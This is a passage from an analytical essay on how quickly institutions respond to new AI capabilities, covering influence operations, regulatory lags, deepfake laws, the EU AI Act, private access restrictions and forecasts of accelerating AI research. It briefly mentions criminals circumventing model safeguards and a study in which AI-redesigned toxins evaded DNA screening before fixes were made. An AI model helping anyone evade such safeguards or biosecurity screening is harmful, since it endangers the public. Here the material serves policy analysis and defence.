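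Influence operations have usually achieved less. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on ten operations that it had disrupted, several of which had used its models to write political posts and comments. A marketing company in the Philippines ran one of these, producing large numbers of short comments for Facebook and TikTok. Like most of the influence operations in the report, it had attracted very little attention from real people when OpenAI closed the accounts.

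An extortionist needs only one frightened victim with money, so being able to attack 17 organisations instead of two is a large advantage. Changing public opinion, however, requires many people to notice and care, so more text doesn't help much if nobody reads it or passes it on.

Extortion and hacking were already illegal, so the offenders in these cases were protected only by the time it took someone to notice them. A developer can close an account within minutes of spotting it, faster than any court could act, but the person may open another or switch to a downloaded model.

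That possibility is the main weakness of the reports as evidence. Each developer sees only what people do on its own services, and nobody keeps records of what criminals do with models that run on their own hardware. The people who get caught may also be the careless ones. If reported cases double in a year, crime may have doubled, or the developers may have become twice as good at finding it. Even a complete list of cases wouldn't show how much harm AI had added, because some of these people would have committed similar crimes without it.

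### A new party in Japan

In July 2024 Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo without party backing. An AI version of Anno answered about 8,600 questions from voters on YouTube during the 17-day campaign, and his team used AI to sort the public's suggestions and revise its manifesto. He finished fifth of 56 candidates, with about 154,000 votes, or 2.3 per cent.

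Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, in May 2025. That July it won about 2.6 per cent of the national party vote and one seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament, and in February 2026 it won 11 seats in the lower house. Few new parties anywhere have done as well so quickly. Team Mirai had far less money and staff than its established rivals, and everything it did with AI was legal.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed, because the votes reflect the whole campaign and there was no matching campaign without AI to compare it with. The avatar answered 8,600 questions in 17 days, which a small campaign couldn't have done without it. But its novelty also brought free news coverage, and the next candidate to try it will get less. Anno was also already a published novelist with a degree from Japan's most prestigious university. By 2026 the party also stood out for opposing a consumption tax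 cut that nearly all its rivals supported, which may have won it more votes than any software did.

### More output without more success

AI has raised output most in software, where researchers can measure each stage from coding to downloads. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

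So most of the extra code never became an extra product. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what doesn't, and these steps seem to have sped up much less than writing the code. The new products also had to compete for users' time, which hadn't increased. If total downloads had stayed the same, 30 per cent more releases would have left the average release with 23 per cent fewer downloads. Cheap political ads also had to compete for people's limited time.

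Download counts miss some benefits. A shopkeeper who writes a program to manage her own stock gains from it even if nobody else installs it. Some of the software may also find users later. But a group that hopes to earn money or influence before institutions respond needs other people to want what it makes within that time.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, a random half of whom were given access to an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start improved by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. Both groups received similar advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. The adviser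 ran on GPT-4, which is far less capable than current models, so a repeat might well find larger gains. It might also find the same split, because owners would still have to choose which advice to follow.

This limits how far AI can shorten the build-up time. Suppose a small company used to need six months to write its software, two to test it and four to find customers. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, a generous reading of a 180 per cent rise in activity, that stage takes just over two months and the total falls from 12 months to about 8. Even instantaneous writing would save only another two months. To get much below six months in total, the company would have to test faster or find customers sooner. Medvi found customers quickly because millions of people were already looking for what it sold.

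## How quickly institutions have responded to AI

AI lets small groups work faster, but they gain less from this if institutions speed up too. Governments have now made enough AI rules that some response lags can be measured, although many of the rules are too new to have been enforced.

### Six milestones

The 2026 LessWrong study that dates the first rules for aviation and nuclear power also tracks six AI milestones in China, the European Union, the United States and Britain. They include ChatGPT, the more capable GPT-4, self-driving cars and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The study measures the lag from each capability's appearance to the first binding rule. Cases without such a rule by the end of 2025 are treated as right-censored, meaning that only a minimum lag is known.

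China was fastest wherever it had made a rule. It took 5.0 months for GPT-4, 8.5 for ChatGPT and about 9.5 for self-driving cars. The study puts the EU's median between 32.1 and 62.2 months. The United States and Britain have no median because most of their rules were still pending or they had chosen voluntary commitments instead. The United States did, however, regulate self-driving cars within two years.

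These numbers come from fewer separate responses than they seem to. China's rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) took effect on 15 August 2023. That was 5.0 months after GPT-4's release and 8.5 months after ChatGPT's, so a single set of rules accounts for both results. The EU's figures fit the same pattern, since its first duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025:

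| Model | Announced | Months until China's rules | Months until the EU's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 38.6 | 62.2 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 8.5 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5.0 | 28.6 |

Each column describes rules that arrived on a single day, so the steep drop in lag down a column is not evidence that regulators were speeding up. A model released a week before that day would have had a lag of one week. The study's author suspects the same effect in the EU data.

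This may also explain why the study gives two medians for China, 10.2 months and 31 months. The longer one comes from a "collapsed milestone analysis", which the study doesn't define. My best guess is that this analysis merges successive language models into one milestone, which removes the shortest lags and measures the response from the release of GPT-3. China's earlier rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, 31 months after GPT-3, and the EU's figure of 62 months in the same analysis also fits a GPT-3 starting point. If that is right, 31 months is the better estimate of how long China took to regulate language models.

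Even that rule left small groups a lot of freedom. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, so it mainly applied to ChatGPT's Chinese rivals. A shop could use AI to write its own advertisements without dealing with the regulator, unlike a startup launching a public chatbot. The Chinese government also wanted to encourage the industry, and its early rules probably signaled support more than they restricted anyone.

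The study contrasts these lags with the much longer one for aviation and with the 58 years between the first telephone patent and the creation of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Nuclear power was an exception, partly because it began as a government project.

But these lags are measured from different stages of each technology's development. Aviation's is counted from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, when nobody could buy a ticket, while AI's is counted from the release of ChatGPT, a finished product that reached 100 million users in about two months. Counting from the first scheduled American passenger airline, in 1914, would cut aviation's lag from 23 years to 12. The telephone's lag falls to 34 years if it ends in 1910, when Congress put telephone companies under an existing federal commission. AI rules have probably still come faster than rules for either technology,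 but the difference is smaller than it first appears.

Public attention may be one reason. The study counted about one regulatory event every seven months before ChatGPT and one a month afterwards, although no major disaster had prompted them. Its statistical tests couldn't establish whether attention caused the increase. Biological AI received less attention, and by the end of 2025 none of the four jurisdictions had a binding rule specifically for tools like AlphaFold 2, which was then five years old.

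### Old laws used on new technology

Italy acted on ChatGPT sooner than China because it didn't need a new rule. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after the launch, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' personal data. Liguori and Foco (2023) report in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* that the order followed heavy media coverage. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply, or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off for Italian users and refunded subscribers for March, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*.

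On 11 April the authority gave OpenAI until the end of the month to carry out a list of agreed measures, according to Mondaq's *The DPA suspends ChatGPT service in Italy* (2023), and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. An Italian freelancer who relied on it therefore lost access for about four weeks because of a dispute over how OpenAI handled data, and could then use it as before.

The 120 days were not typical, even for this regulator. Data Protection Report's *Italian Garante bans ChatGPT from processing personal data of Italian data subjects* (2023) mentions a February 2023 order against Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot. Replika had been available since 2017, and the EU privacy law applied in both cases had been in effect since May 2018, so the authority took nearly five years to act. The chatbot had changed over that time, and some of the authority's concerns may have been recent.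 Still, a fairly obscure app could evidently go much longer without regulatory action than one as widely discussed as ChatGPT.

The American response to AI robocalls looks faster still. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), adopted on 2 February and released on 8 February, confirmed that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers cloned voices. The FCC only had to decide that a cloned voice is artificial, and the ruling took effect at once.

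The FCC's ruling was narrower than many headlines implied. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) notes that calls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as recorded ones, so a caller generally needs the recipient's consent. The FCC had begun an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 15 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That was two months before the New Hampshire calls.

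The FCC ruled within 18 days of the calls, but its response to the technology took much longer. Lyrebird, a Canadian startup, demonstrated cloned voices of politicians in April 2017, and another startup, ElevenLabs, began offering cheap voice cloning to anyone in January 2023. Counted from Lyrebird's demonstration, the response lag was about 82 months and the diffusion delay about 69, which leaves a window of 13 months. During that window, Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a separate rule against faking caller ID. If the window closed only then, it lasted about 20 months.

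### Sexual deepfakes

Existing law helped much less against sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos that show a real person naked or having sex. In late 2017 a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses, and by January 2018 a free program let others make their own. Many American states already banned sharing intimate images without consent, but these laws often assumed the picture showed the victim's own body. Federal law also protected websites from most liability for what their users posted.

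Virginia extended its law to fake images in July 2019, and other states followed. Congress acted only in 2025, and President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May of that year (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The act immediately made it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or fake intimate images of someone without consent. Platforms had a year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing that duty and opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply (FTC, 2026).

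The EU has gone further by banning AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The following table lists these cases, counting each window up to the day the limit took effect.

| Practice | Open to small groups from | Limit took effect | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
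| Using ChatGPT, Italy | 30 November 2022 | 30 March 2023 | 4 months, then reopened |
| Robocalls with cloned voices, United States | January 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 13 months |
| Publishing sexual deepfakes, Virginia | January 2018 | July 2019 | 18 months |
| Publishing sexual deepfakes, US federal law | January 2018 | 19 May 2025 | 88 months |
| Leaving them online after a request, US federal law | January 2018 | 19 May 2026 | 100 months |
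| Offering AI tools that make them, EU-wide law | January 2018 | 2 December 2026 | 107 months |

EU officials evidently could have banned deepfake tools much sooner if they had wanted to, since little of the delay came from writing the law. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, and the ban applied less than nine months later. Officials had known about deepfakes since at least 2021, when the first draft of the AI Act proposed that people should label them.

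In the robocall case, regulators had an older law with a broad phrase they could apply, a single agency was in charge, and a president was among the victims. Deepfakes mostly harmed women without much political influence, and no federal agency was clearly responsible for them. The objection that existing law already applies is therefore right about cloned voices but only partly right about deepfakes. The speed of the technology does not seem to have determined how long the response took in either case.

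### Laws for the largest developers

Many of the best-known new AI laws don't apply to small groups at all. Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

| Law | In force from | Some of its duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
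| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California and New York define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York copied California's threshold and cut its maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

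New York's law also puts lighter duties on smaller developers, such as publishing a report about each new frontier model, but only if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a training run would take roughly 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at typical efficiency, and would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. The law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

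These laws can still affect small groups through the models they rent. If a developer's safety framework commits it to blocking help with cyberattacks, customers who seek that help will have their requests refused or their accounts closed. Someone who runs a downloaded model won't notice any change, because the law applies to the developer, not the user. Medvi, whose warning letter concerned drug marketing, wouldn't have come under any of the three laws either.

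New York is at least preparing to enforce its law. The state opened registration on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to police AI, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

### The EU AI Act's moving dates

The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, and parts of it apply to small companies. It became law on 1 August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

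| What applies | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on particular uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI output by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
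| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The longest delay, 16 months, applies to high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. Without the standards, companies would have had to prove their products were safe enough before anyone had specified how.

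Suppose two founders sell software that ranks job applicants. Under the old timetable, they would have needed a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment by August 2026. Now they have until December 2027, five years after ChatGPT's launch. They may have even longer. Cuatrecasas explains that a system lawfully on the market before that date can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. This rewards companies that enter early, but AI products change often, and one major redesign would end the exemption. Privacy and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

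The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models were binding for a year before it could penalize developers for breaking them. During that year, the European Commission held technical discussions with developers, most of whom had signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. The rules therefore probably influenced the large companies well before enforcement began in August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's launch. It is less certain that the Commission can enforce them firmly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

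The deepfake ban is the part of the act most likely to put a small group out of business, since a couple of programmers can build a "nudify" app on top of a free image model. It applies to anyone who offers a system intended to make such images, and to providers of general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. It also applies to businesses that use a system for this purpose. The 2024 act exempted purely personal use, so making such images at home is probably still left to national criminal law.

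Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A small company with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, which its owners might treat as a business expense. Authorities can also order its app off the market, and that threat matters more to a company with only one product.

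### Private gatekeepers

A company that controls access to a technology can limit its use on the day it comes out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model, both released on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

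Small groups therefore got the new model at once for most work. For restricted work, their access depends on who they are. A three-person security company may get Mythos if Anthropic approves it, but a criminal has to get around Fable's safeguards or wait for a comparable open-weight model. An honest amateur without an organisation may be worst off, since they can't apply for access and won't break the rules to get it.

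Many sellers of synthetic DNA have also acted ahead of the law by checking orders against lists of dangerous sequences. The LessWrong study describes a project in which researchers used AI to redesign known toxins so that these checks would miss them. Detection rates were as low as 23 per cent. After the researchers and screening providers worked together on fixes, detection rose to as much as 97 per cent. These fixes probably did more to limit the misuse of biological AI than any law had done by then, although a buyer can still look for a seller who doesn't check.

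AI had made scientific papers much quicker to write, and monthly submissions to arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. Moderators were also seeing more papers with little in them. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

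The cap may still have had an effect, because submissions might have risen even more without it. If they had kept doubling every two years, October's total would have been about 41,500, slightly below the actual figure. So there is no sign of a reduction, but a single month is weak evidence, and autumn is often a busy time for papers.

A cap like this may not reduce the total much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 36,000 of 40,000 papers come from people who submit one or two a month, and the other 4,000 come from 800 people who submit five each. Limiting those 800 people to two papers each removes 2,400 papers, or 6 per cent of the total, and fewer if their co-authors submit some of the papers instead. AI has made most researchers a little faster, and a limit on the most prolific ones has little effect on the extra papers from everyone else.

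### Rules that don't stop the practice

The arXiv cap was in force, and arXiv could apply it automatically, but the number of papers kept growing. The cap's effect depended on how many papers each person posted. From 1 October, a researcher who had been posting ten AI-written papers a month alone could no longer post most of them, while a laboratory of ten people who each posted one a month was unaffected.

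It therefore makes sense to date the end of a window separately for each kind of user, just as diffusion delays differ between them. The total amount of activity is a poor guide, because it can rise while a rule works perfectly on the people it covers, or fall for an unrelated reason. A better test is whether a newcomer can still do the same thing at roughly the same cost and risk. By that test, Italy's order closed the window for ordinary users only while it was in force. The FCC's ruling closed it for callers who can't afford a large fine, but may have changed nothing for callers abroad whom American regulators can't identify.

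The TAKE IT DOWN Act probably ended large platforms' ability to ignore removal requests without penalty and reduced, but did not end, the opportunity to publish deepfakes under a false name. The FTC can easily find a large platform and act against it, while an anonymous publisher risks prison only if the police trace them. Until there are figures on removals and prosecutions, May 2025 is only the earliest possible date for the end of the gap between the spread of deepfakes and the institutional response.

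A private restriction can also stop working without anyone withdrawing it. The previous estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability. If that lag holds, a model comparable to Mythos could become available to download between March and June 2027. It might take longer if other developers follow Moonshot and remove hacking material from their models' training. Once such a model is available, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos will no longer keep the ability from anyone who can run the downloaded model.

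## Whether AI will outpace the usual lag: models and forecasts

Many forecasters expect AI to improve even faster from here. This could lengthen the window between the spread of a new capability and the institutional response, but even if it doesn't, more could change within each window.

Suppose the gap between a capability's spread and the institutional response lasts 24 months, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every eight months. That length doubles three times during the gap, so AI that could do one-hour tasks at the start can do eight-hour tasks, a full working day, by the end. If the doubling time falls to four months, the length doubles six times in the same period.

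| Window | Doubling time | Doublings | A one-hour limit grows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8 months | 3 | 8 hours |
| 24 months | 4 months | 6 | 64 hours |
| 16 months | 4 months | 4 | 16 hours |
| 12 months | 4 months | 3 | 8 hours |

In the third row, institutions have shortened the window by a third, but more doublings still occur within it than in the first row. To get back to three doublings, they would have to halve the original window.

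Four months is a realistic doubling time for coding tasks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. On those estimates, there would be five or six doublings in 24 months instead of about four.

More change within a window doesn't always help the groups already in it. If a company sells a tool for chaining one-hour tasks together, the model may be able to do the whole job without it a year later. Each doubling also gives newcomers another chance to overtake the pioneers.

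### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In that timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the US government would have chosen a much riskier course with only a day to decide.

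The argument depends on people and institutions not keeping up with technology, because if everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also give the example of the FDA, which in 2020 held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If institutions kept to schedules like this while technology moved ten times as fast, a two-year response lag would contain 20 years of change at the old pace.

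The case for such a speed-up starts with the number of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI "researchers" of fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

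More researchers don't produce proportionally more progress, because they duplicate each other's work and because the easy discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplication and β at 2.4 to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Making progress ten times as fast then takes about 21.5 times as much research effort (10^(1/0.75)). Keeping up that pace as ideas get harder to find means increasing the effort by 40 per cent a year, ten times the usual rate, which multiplies it by another 29 over a decade. So fitting a century of progress into a decade requires effort to reach roughly 620 times today's level. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold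 in the decade after AI matches human researchers, and the model gives more than 300 years' worth of progress.

An obvious objection is that research takes more than thinking. Drug trials take years however many people analyse them, and a laboratory can't run experiments without equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, and that rapid progress in fields like mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere. But in a footnote they try a different model, in which extra researchers eventually run out of work they can do in parallel. In this model, the ten-million-fold increase makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast as it does now, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They acknowledge that it is then no longer clear that a century of progress would fit into a decade. The figure of 300 years therefore depends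 heavily on how well a huge number of AI researchers could work in parallel.

Small groups would also be held back, because the customers, banks and landlords they depend on would fail to keep up too. A founder might build a product in a day and still wait weeks for a bank account or a first order. The compressed century is therefore a better reason to expect more change in each window than to expect small groups to have more usable time.

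### Opinions about regulators and measurements of AI

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI development outpaces traditional governance cycles. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, much like Collingridge's dilemma of control. They also think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

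*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, found similar pessimism. Eighty-one per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI development would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it over the next ten years. One respondent pointed out that the EU AI Act took years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed and premature.

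*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts international negotiations, which take years, with AI models that change monthly or even weekly. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because most new models don't need new rules. A ban on publishing sexual deepfakes covers images from next year's model as well as this year's. The pace of releases matters more for rules that name a specific capability or set a computing power threshold.

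Surveys like these collect opinions, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It spent 11 weeks there in 2026 with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

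METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

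Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post about public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

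If other leading developers have also sped up, small groups that rely on open-weight models could fall further behind even if the delay before open models catch up stays the same. When progress is twice as fast, a four-month lag leaves an open model as far behind in ability as an eight-month lag did before. These groups would still get better tools every year, but the tools of their better-equipped rivals would improve more.

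### The AI Futures forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027, meaning, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

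Their extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These forecasts don't independently confirm METR's finding, since METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change.

The forecasts also changed very quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's assessment implied. It was reasonable for them to revise their forecasts, but forecasts that can change this much because of one study of one company could change again.

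*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that forecasters have almost no settled forecasts against which to check their methods, and that definitions make an enormous difference. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look very late. The 69-year gap shows how long researchers thought it could take to put a capability to use, although the wording of the questions probably explains part of it.

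If the AI Futures forecasts are right, build-up time could fall a lot. One person could direct AI that does the work of an office, and would mainly wait for customers, permits and deliveries. Diffusion delay is harder to predict. A company with a superhuman AI researcher might keep it for internal use, and for some time small groups would get only its products, or nothing.

The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and that assumption is becoming less certain. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from late November that Anthropic had paused training of its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI also called for slower development, but gave no details. Two weeks is short compared with the years legislation can take, but a longer pause by several companies would make the forecast dates too early.

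Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI transforms society and nobody organises against it. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore produce political movements, and new rules, before the technology arrives. Most of the windows described earlier opened because few people saw the practice coming. If Jedlička is right, the response lag could be short or even negative for the most widely feared uses of AI, while institutions continue to ignore less frightening ones.

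### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when most law firms adopt the tool.

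They think each step has its own speed limit. Developers have to turn a model into a reliable product, and organisations then have to change how they work, as factories did for electricity. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers had to learn from real driving. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent.

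Those figures are from an early stage of adoption and probably understate current use. But the difference between 40 per cent of people and a few per cent of hours illustrates the argument, because a person can try a chatbot in a minute but reorganising a hospital around one takes years.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" to mean change throughout the economy, which can take decades even when small groups face no diffusion delay. Slow change in large organisations may even help small groups, because incumbents then take longer to copy them. An insurer with 20,000 employees and old software, for example, may need years. A two-person company has nothing to reorganise, but it will still have to wait if its customers are large organisations that must change before they can use its product. On this argument, the build-up time should be short for groups that sell to consumers and long for those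 that sell to hospitals or banks.

It is much less reassuring about crime. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow economic change therefore doesn't imply slow growth in misuse. Like Toner, they think that restricting the best models can only delay misuse, and they expect the delay to last just a few months.

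They recommend resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, as well as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

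The advice to build resilience is close to Toner's advice to prepare during the adaptation buffer, and it has the same weakness. Resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt that the US federal government is good at providing either. If governments are too slow to pass rules, they may also be too slow to protect thousands of hospitals and schools.

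### Faster regulators and defenders

Institutions can use AI too, and earlier automation has helped people defend software against attack. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws, have for years worked on a scale no human could match. Criminals could download them too, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and an OpenAI grant programme now aim to give defenders a similar advantage with AI, although Kapoor and Narayanan consider them too small on their own.

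Nobody appears to have published comparable evidence for regulators, such as a measurement showing that an agency began enforcing a limit sooner because it used AI. An agency could use AI to read complaints, search for illegal products or draft rules, but these aren't always the slow steps.

Suppose a rule takes 30 months: six to notice the problem, eight to study it and draft the rule, ten for consultation and votes, and six to prepare for enforcement. If AI cuts the first stage to one month and the second to two, the total falls to 19 months. The remaining stages still take 16 months, however fast the software gets. If the doubling time for AI's abilities has meanwhile fallen from eight months to four, the regulator faces more change during the process than before, even though it works faster. Abilities double nearly five times in the 19 months, compared with fewer than four times in the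 original 30.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to improve decisions, but think that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how quickly decisions are made. Politicians could choose to shorten consultation periods or let agencies act provisionally, but this would give people less opportunity to object to a bad rule. Private gatekeepers have fewer such constraints.

### The Asynchrony Model

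The Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model is one attempt to quantify the race between AI and institutions. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) uses it to compare two ways for institutions to catch up, starting earlier and rolling out rules faster.

The model has two S-shaped curves, each running from 0 to 1. One represents the spread of the technology and the other represents how much of it institutions cover. With time t in years since ChatGPT's launch, they are:

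technology = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))

coverage = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.394/r)(t − m))), where m = s + r/2

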